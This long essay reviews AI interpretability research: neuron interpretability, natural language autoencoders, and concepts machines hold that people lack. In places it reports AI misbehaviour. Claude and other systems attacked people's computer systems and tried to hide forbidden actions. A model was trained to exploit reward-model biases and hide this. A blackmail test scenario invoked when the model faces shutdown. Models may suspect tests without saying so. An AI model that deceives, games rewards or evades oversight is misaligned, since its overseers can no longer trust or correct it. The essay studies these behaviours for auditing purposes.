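In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its own evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It became the standard example of superposition because the network seemed to store the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron recovers it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports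 Cammarata's view that the neuron that fires for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

Cammarata also retrained the image model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts. This is good evidence against superposition in that model, because superposition should cause the most mixing in networks with too few neurons.

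Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models that seem to respond to a jumble of things have often picked up those things by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the audits behind the 90% figure, about 7% of neurons had two related functions (again counting positive and negative responses separately), and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

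Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong responses well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. However, some neurons had several unrelated functions.

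Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found similar results with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John, so anyone relying on that description would miss what the two cases have in common. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

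The critics mostly dispute how much follows from this. According to the same report on Cammarata's essay, Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

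*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) reports how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share rose from 7.8% to 12% when the test included a group of always-active neurons that the original test had left alone.

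The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate behaviour nobody has seen. A description that predicts a neuron's responses to familiar text may fail on the unusual prompts that bring out such behaviour.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because the first is about what single neurons respond to and the second is about how the whole model works. If each of 286,000 neurons had an accurate ten-word description, the descriptions for one token would run to nearly three million words and still wouldn't explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. The evidence favours Cammarata's narrower claim that neurons aren't impossible to interpret. Readable neurons also make explanations easier to propose and test, and they remove one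 reason for using a flexible map. But nobody has used them to give a complete account of a large model's behaviour.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal before most of this neuron evidence appeared. The reasons it gives in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* include persistent error in learned dictionaries, concepts that overlap across several layers, and networks that compensate for interventions, which blurs the results. Models also increasingly work through long conversations and use other software, which makes the process much more complicated to explain.

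The DeepMind team also criticized its own methods. For months it had measured progress by how accurately its dictionaries rebuilt activations, without knowing how much error would be acceptable. It now prefers tasks with a checkable result, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Learned features did no better, and the researchers succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The DeepMind team still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work.

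Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the concern that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, as well as a growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time or which part of its situation led it to act. They can answer these questions about one incident without explaining the rest of the network.

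Lindsey's update appeared ten days after Shone and Dunlap's results, so those more encouraging findings about neurons have not made complete explanation the team's main goal again. The team continues some basic research and now also studies models at levels higher than their individual components.

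## Translating internal states into sentences

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that seems to let investigators read in English what a model was "thinking" when it broke a rule. Like a sparse autoencoder, it turns an activation into a code and rebuilds the activation from that code, but its code is a few lines of ordinary text instead of dictionary entries that someone still has to label.

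### Into English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of the model they want to read. One becomes the verbalizer, which turns an activation into text. The other becomes the reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats five steps:

1. Run some text through the original model, which stays unchanged, and save the activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
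2. Insert the activation into a prompt for the verbalizer, in a place where a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
3. Give the reconstructor these snippets and nothing else about the original text. It produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.
4. Measure the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the two lists.
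5. Adjust both copies to reduce the loss.

Training the reconstructor is straightforward because its correct output is the original activation. But nobody has a correct description to train the verbalizer on, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the closest reconstructions.

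The usual score is

*fraction of variance explained = 1 − reconstruction loss / loss from always guessing the average activation*

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder's loss is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with ordinary training on examples. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8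 in three Claude models.

The loss doesn't reward truth. A description scores well if the reconstructor can use it, even if it is false or unreadable. Some early runs without the Claude-written summaries degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. The summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style keep the text readable. If the descriptions are also true, it is because the summaries were mostly true or because true text happens to convey an activation efficiently.

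### A rabbit, a mouse and a Russian reply

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings.

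This is evidence that the model uses the state the verbalizer described, but pushing a model towards "mouse" might simply make it write about mice. A second experiment avoids that problem. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. They concluded that the description had captured a belief behind the model's choice.

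Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that it must be a belief. The edit may work like adding a statement to the prompt that even numbers are penalized. It would have the same effect if the state were a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The result is also fragile, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

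The Russian case is more convincing because the descriptions led to a guess about something outside the model that could easily have been wrong. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to switch to and hardly any other foreign language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. However, a few published successes don't show how often such guesses are wrong.

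The team also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. Documents about an invented Oxford study had taught it that the programs that score answers in training are biased, for example toward recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that AI auditors with the autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the data that had implanted it. Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

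That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, while descriptions from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way up never mentioned the scoring programs. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model organism, so it had been trained on the invented study too, and some of its descriptions may have come from what it had already learned rather than from the activation. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the model was using at a particular moment, though it hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what training put into the model.

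### Suspicion that a model does not voice

Developers test models in staged situations, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one such test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that the situation was staged, but the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

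To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as suspicious if the description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic reports, Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. The figure was 16% in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although it never voiced suspicion there. In ordinary conversations, it was below 1%. In seven of the 16 sets of tests, the rate exceeded 5% although the model never voiced suspicion.

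The researchers could not observe how suspicious the model really was, so they checked whether their measure changed when suspicion should have changed. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

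These checks show that the measure tracks some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state recording only that a prompt looks artificial, or follows the format of a known benchmark, would have passed all three checks. Some of the descriptions fit that reading. For example, one description that the grader counted as a sign of suspicion mentioned that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. The measure also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

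Researchers could separate the two readings by using prompts whose format doesn't match the situation, such as a real student pasting in an exam question or a test disguised well enough to look like an ordinary request. The state should respond to other clues about who is asking if it represents suspicion, but not if it represents format.

A low reading is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. In the blackmail test, the measure detected suspicion less often than it appeared explicitly in the model's responses. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

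### How much of the text is true

People can check a description's claims about the input by reading the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model do this for Opus 4.6. The input supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named people and things, and 24% about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

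False claims were usually related to the subject, and true ones were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The team therefore looks for repeated themes in the descriptions and checks them by other methods. This is sensible, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice works best for ordinary behaviour, where people need it least and researchers have other methods to check against. Researchers may have no such methods for a hidden goal in a model that nobody built as a test.

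Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state from describing what it does, and use this distinction to explain how false text can score well. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to locate the state from the list of words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without raising the loss.

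In August 2026 Zhang and Turner tested how much depends on the summaries at the start. They trained one autoencoder on a small Qwen model in the usual way and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the main results:

| Starting summaries | Fraction of variance explained | Plausible claims after training |
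|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning that they were not true of the text. Few of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible either, and reinforcement learning reduced their share from 21% to 7.6%. Opus 4.6's autoencoder makes many more true claims, so the small model's rate is a poor guide to the larger one's. Yet its reconstruction score is only 0.61, which shows that a better score need not mean truer text.

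*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the reconstruction of an activation depends on each claim in its description, by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The replacement made the reconstruction detectably worse for about 2% of 1,517 claims from a published autoencoder for Qwen. This is a lower bound because the method is insensitive, and a similar check found a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Much of the missing detail also seems to be absent from the activation itself, since probes were about a third as accurate for specific facts as for the general subject. The reconstruction score seems to depend on the gist of the description, since paraphrasing kept 89% of the score while masking the content words left 4%.

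Dingeto also found that a verbalizer and its reconstructor can develop a private code, in which false words carry information that only the pair can use. To know the truth exactly, Dingeto trained small networks on stories made from templates and saved the activation partway through each story. In one of them, Mia is in a forest with a compass and later juggles:

| Detail | Story | Verbalizer's text | Drop in score when the word changes |
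|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity, not yet reached | juggle | paint | 0.14 |

The reconstruction depended on "market" and "mirror", which are false, and hardly at all on "Mia", which is true. It depended most on "paint", although the network had not yet read about any activity. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never worked with the verbalizer, the share of coded words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

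Such codes don't seem to explain most false claims in full-sized autoencoders. In the Claude models, shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between published autoencoders for Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's descriptions were no more useful to Qwen's reconstructor than to Gemma's, but Gemma's descriptions showed some sign of a private code.

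### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle, the kind of model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried on hidden lies, answers questions about an activation. A researcher might ask which language a text is in, or whether the model represents its input as a likely test. Training an oracle requires examples with known answers, such as activations from a conversation in which a hidden instruction specified how the model should behave.

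A researcher can ask an oracle about a particular subject, whereas a verbalizer may never mention it. But the wording of the question can suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle can make a plausible guess without using the activation. A verbalizer that brings up Russian unprompted had no such clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names when asked about a request for help getting past electronic locks.

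Either kind of reader may be repeating what was in the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods: Patchscopes, which needs no training, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. With a Llama model, LIT correctly answered 64% of questions about facts such as a country's currency, and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also answered 64% correctly when given the original text instead of activations. In further tests, the researchers gave the reading model knowledge that the target model lacked, and the reading model often answered from that knowledge.

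This study's main objection also applies to some of the evidence for natural language autoencoders, although the study did not test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the five evaluations they used to track training. An auditor who already has the input gains little from an accurate summary of it. The Russian case and the hidden motive are better evidence, because the relevant facts were not in the text the model was reading.

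### Gavagai

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a deeper doubt about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist studying a language unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To test this guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes when speakers agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at one points at the others, so the speakers' answers fit all three translations.

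The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Speakers should say yes if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the question uses the local word for "same", which the linguist also has to translate. Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs with", and then a yes fits "rabbit part" too. Quine concluded that translation manuals could conflict with one another even if each agreed with everything speakers are disposed to say. In his view, no fact settles which manual is right.

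In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson argues that an interpreter has to work out what a stranger believes and what the stranger's words mean together. In his example, Kurt, a German speaker, accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. An interpreter can infer that it means "it is raining" only by assuming that Kurt can tell when it rains. If Kurt regularly mistook rain for dry weather, the sentence might mean that it is dry.

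Davidson's remedy is the principle of charity, under which interpreters choose the translation that makes speakers right as often as is plausible, judged by the interpreters' own standards. He thought we could not understand anyone without it. If a speaker seems wrong about nearly everything, the interpreter has probably misidentified what the speaker is talking about. Charity rules out many perverse translations, though Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain.

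The Claude-written summaries build something like charity into the autoencoder. Claude describes what a competent reader would have in mind at each point, and the verbalizer starts by attributing that to the model. This is a reasonable guess for a capable model reading ordinary text. If a description of a passage on Korean history names a chronicle the passage doesn't mention, it is also reasonable to attribute the error to the verbalizer before concluding that the model misread the passage.

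But charity can't be used to check a model's accuracy, because a charitable interpreter assumes that the model is mostly right. Such an interpreter of the predictor in the diamond vault might report what a sensible person would believe, as the human simulator does. Charity is more useful for checking honesty, since someone who assumes that a model knows a plain fact can notice when the model's answers deny it.

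### Whether the false start is a case of indeterminacy

Zhang and Turner's two verbalizers gave conflicting descriptions of the same activations and scored almost equally, but the descriptions are not rival manuals in Quine's sense. Quine's manuals have to agree with all possible evidence, and these descriptions conflict with evidence that is easy to get. For a passage about exercise equipment, the normal verbalizer described marketing for an exercise programme, and the one with the false start described a book. Anyone who reads the passage can see that it is not about a book. The judge needed evidence of this kind to call 99.3% of the claims implausible.

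Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for the high score, and neither requires indeterminacy. One is that a few true fragments account for most of it. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. If this explanation is right, the two descriptions agree in the part the reconstructor mainly uses, and much of the rest adds little to the reconstruction.

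The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If passages about dogs regularly led to false claims about cats, a reconstructor could learn that "cats" indicates dogs. The verbalizer would then be using English words in a new sense, as Dingeto's networks did with "market". An interpreter who applied Davidson's principle to the verbalizer would translate its "cats" as "dogs" and recover the truth. The two verbalizers' accounts would then be compatible, because they would express the same content in different vocabularies.

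Denamganaï proves that the reconstruction score can't detect such a change of vocabulary. Suppose someone swaps descriptions according to a fixed rule, so that every text about dogs becomes one about cats and the reverse, and adds a step that undoes the swap before the reconstructor reads the text:

*verbalizer → swap → undo the swap → reconstructor*

The reconstructor receives the same input as before, so the reconstruction scores don't change, but a person who reads the swapped text would be misled. No score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Many accounts pass the test because it leaves out evidence that would distinguish them, as with the thousands of explanations that fit one logic gate.

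The false-start experiment therefore shows that one test is too weak. The rhyme is a better candidate for real indeterminacy. One translator might write that the model plans to end the line with "rabbit", and another that it expects the line to end that way. Because the model writes by predicting, every intervention might affect the plan and the expectation in the same way. If so, Quine would say that nothing makes one translation right. But both translations would predict the same poem, so an auditor has less reason to worry about them than about translations whose predictions differ and haven't been tested.

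### Checks that separate one translation from another

An intervention can test whether a description is right about the role an internal state plays. Šekrst and Geld use an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both pick out Texas, so an idealised reconstructor could rebuild the same internal state from either description. Only the second gives a clue to why Texas matters to the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is evidence that the Texas features had contributed to the original answer.

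Independent readers can show whether a description is useful to anyone except the reconstructor. Denamganaï took about a hundred real conversations for each of two models and had a language model write short accounts of them that were true. It then wrote up to eight rivals to each, changing one or two claims. Another model had to pick out the true account after reading only the verbalizer's description. The score is

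*gain = (score with the right description − score with a description of another conversation) / (1 − score with a description of another conversation)*

For Qwen the two scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma the gain was 26%. A reader given the conversation itself gained 99.7%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from, with gains of 58% or more for Qwen in most of the methods tested. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying and describing. An activation oracle for Gemma gave a gain of 19% when prompted only to describe the text, though oracles aren't trained on that kind of question.

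Ground truth is hardest to get for how a model reached its answer, but planted hints can supply it. Denamganaï gave Qwen and Gemma multiple-choice questions with a hint, which sometimes changed the answer and sometimes pointed to the one the model would have given anyway. The conversations look alike, and the only way to know which case occurred is to run the question without the hint. A linear probe on the activation distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on general-knowledge questions. Yet none of the verbalizer's 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, even though the activation held information about why the model answered as it did.

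This test used two fairly small models and read only one token per question, so the hint might have appeared in a description at another token. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) got a better result with models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave the verbalizer the difference between each trained model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

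Tests like these can also guide training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder reveals hidden knowledge, detects that a hint misled the model and catches a silent fabrication. Scores on all three improved early in training, but some fell with further training. Developers who stop when reconstruction is best may end up with an autoencoder that is less useful for auditing. A set of changes, including letting the autoencoder read several layers and tokens, improved the scores and reduced false claims.

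Researchers who know in advance which facts they will want to check can do so without relying on the text. Dingeto trained a small language model so that probes could easily read whether each of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. A fresh probe then ranked the verbalizer's true claims about those words above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the special training. The probe's AUROC was still 0.95 when Dingeto edited descriptions to insert the false word that harmed the reconstruction score least. The probe had no such advantage for words outside the chosen set, so this check doesn't help with claims that researchers didn't prepare for.

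## Concepts that people do not have

A natural language autoencoder has to describe every activation in existing words. If people have no word for what an activation represents, the verbalizer can only write the nearest phrase or use a familiar word in a new sense, and a reader might not notice that anything is missing.

People could lack a machine's concept for three reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

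| Why people lack it | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has named it yet, but people can learn it | A pattern of rust and vibration that comes before a crack, which inspectors have never noticed | After studying examples, inspectors spot new cases better than colleagues who practised without them |
| It is too long or intricate to hold in mind | A risk score that depends on how 400 measurements combine | People can apply it with a computer but not without one, and every shortened version makes more mistakes |
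| No human could grasp it, however long they had | Perhaps none that anyone could describe | Every way of teaching it to people fails, though other machines learn it easily |

The last reason is much easier to rule out than to establish. One person learning the concept rules that reason out, but if everyone fails, the concept may just be intricate or the teaching may be bad.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

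The best evidence that people can learn a machine's unnamed concepts comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and a search algorithm checks where those moves might lead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network's activations for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

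They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and required that

*direction · activation on the chosen line ≥ direction · activation on the worse line*

at each step. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Many directions can meet this condition, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use few of the numbers. They searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

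They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** For each candidate, they collected other positions where the same direction separated the chosen line from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the final version's move in these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first for positions from grandmasters' games and then for positions from its own games. They kept the direction only if its own games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

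Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

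| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to a central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

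### What the scores leave open

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues, who call their work a proof of concept, report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, so the result is less certain than they suggest.

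The study also had no comparison group, such as one that studied equally surprising moves unrelated to the concepts. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves, though Schut and colleagues point out that players at this level already look for them routinely. AlphaZero's choice counted as correct, so the scores measure agreement with the program, which could be wrong, as KataGo was about its rings of stones.

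Nobody wrote down what any of the concepts was. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the one behind the bishop puzzle, but admitted that it isn't immediately clear what its examples have in common. They also found links between it and the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster may have learned the program's concept or only something that overlaps with it. A chess player can use either, but an auditor who wants to say what a model relied on needs to know whether the person learned the model's own concept.

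A new word might help people learn a concept they do not have. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes work by Hewitt and colleagues that adds words to a model's vocabulary for the machine's own version of a concept, such as what it treats as a "good" answer. It also describes a hypothetical program that teaches a chess concept called "super_chess_37" through conversation, choosing puzzles just beyond what the player already understands. The player could use the name to ask about the concept, but would still have to learn its meaning from the examples.

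### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts may be unusual. In his natural abstraction hypothesis, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes, the researcher John Wentworth proposes that for most systems, only a small summary of the system matters to things far away, and that human concepts are typically such summaries. He also proposes that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same summaries.

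*Natural Latents* gives the example of a gas. Chaos quickly wipes out the information about individual molecules, but the average energy persists, so anyone who wants to predict the gas later has a reason to track it. However, Wentworth and Lorell, in a paper also called *Natural Latents*, allow that two learners that make the same predictions may explain them with completely different internal variables. A machine might also learn all the human concepts and others besides. AlphaZero seems to have done something like this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games, and Schut and colleagues later found concepts in it that seem to be missing from human games.

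*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene. The more tasks a network has to do well, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them, so capable networks should become more alike.

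Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for the captions with the language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

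*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and a measure based on the whole pattern of distances from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

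Further tests have not settled the matter. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among all layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. They also re-examined a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap in neighbours collapses on larger collections of pictures. This happens partly because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together, which makes the test stricter. The overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection.

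Shared neighbours are weak evidence of shared concepts. Two models may both place a bridge near other bridges but use different features to predict whether it is safe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from such similarities. It suggests studying what models do with their representations, which is close to Harding's condition of use. Models may also agree because they were trained on photographs and captions made by people. Human-made training data can't explain the human concepts in AlphaZero, but AlphaZero and human players share the rules of chess.

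Even if machines converged perfectly, people might not share their concepts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may capture different information, as touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Machines that all had a sense people lack could converge on concepts that no person has.

### A definition that nobody can use

An optimist might argue that people could understand any of these concepts if they had enough time:

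1. A network is a finite calculation, so every concept in it has an exact definition.
2. A person can follow each step of that calculation.
3. Therefore a person with enough time can understand every concept in the network.

The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can apply a definition without acquiring the concept. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers. A concept found there is defined exactly by a direction in that layer and the part of the network that computes the numbers. Suppose applying this definition to one chess position takes a billion multiplications. A player who did one every second without a break would need about 32 years to find out whether the concept applied, and would be no better at recognising it in the next position.

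A shorter definition may not exist. Suppose a concept depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a bridge. The facts can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, and each combination either falls under the concept or doesn't, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible concepts. An alphabet of 32 symbols allows only 2^1,000,000 texts of 200,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so nearly all the possible concepts have no definition that short. The concepts that training produces aren't random and may be far more regular, but nothing guarantees that each has a version people can use.

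People can grasp larger concepts by building them from smaller ones. If the 400 measurements in the risk score fall into groups, and each group affects the score only through a single summary, an engineer can learn the summaries first and then how they combine. This doesn't work if the effect of each measurement depends on all the others. The engineer could still use a computer to apply the score, as mathematicians use one to check a proof too long for anyone to survey.

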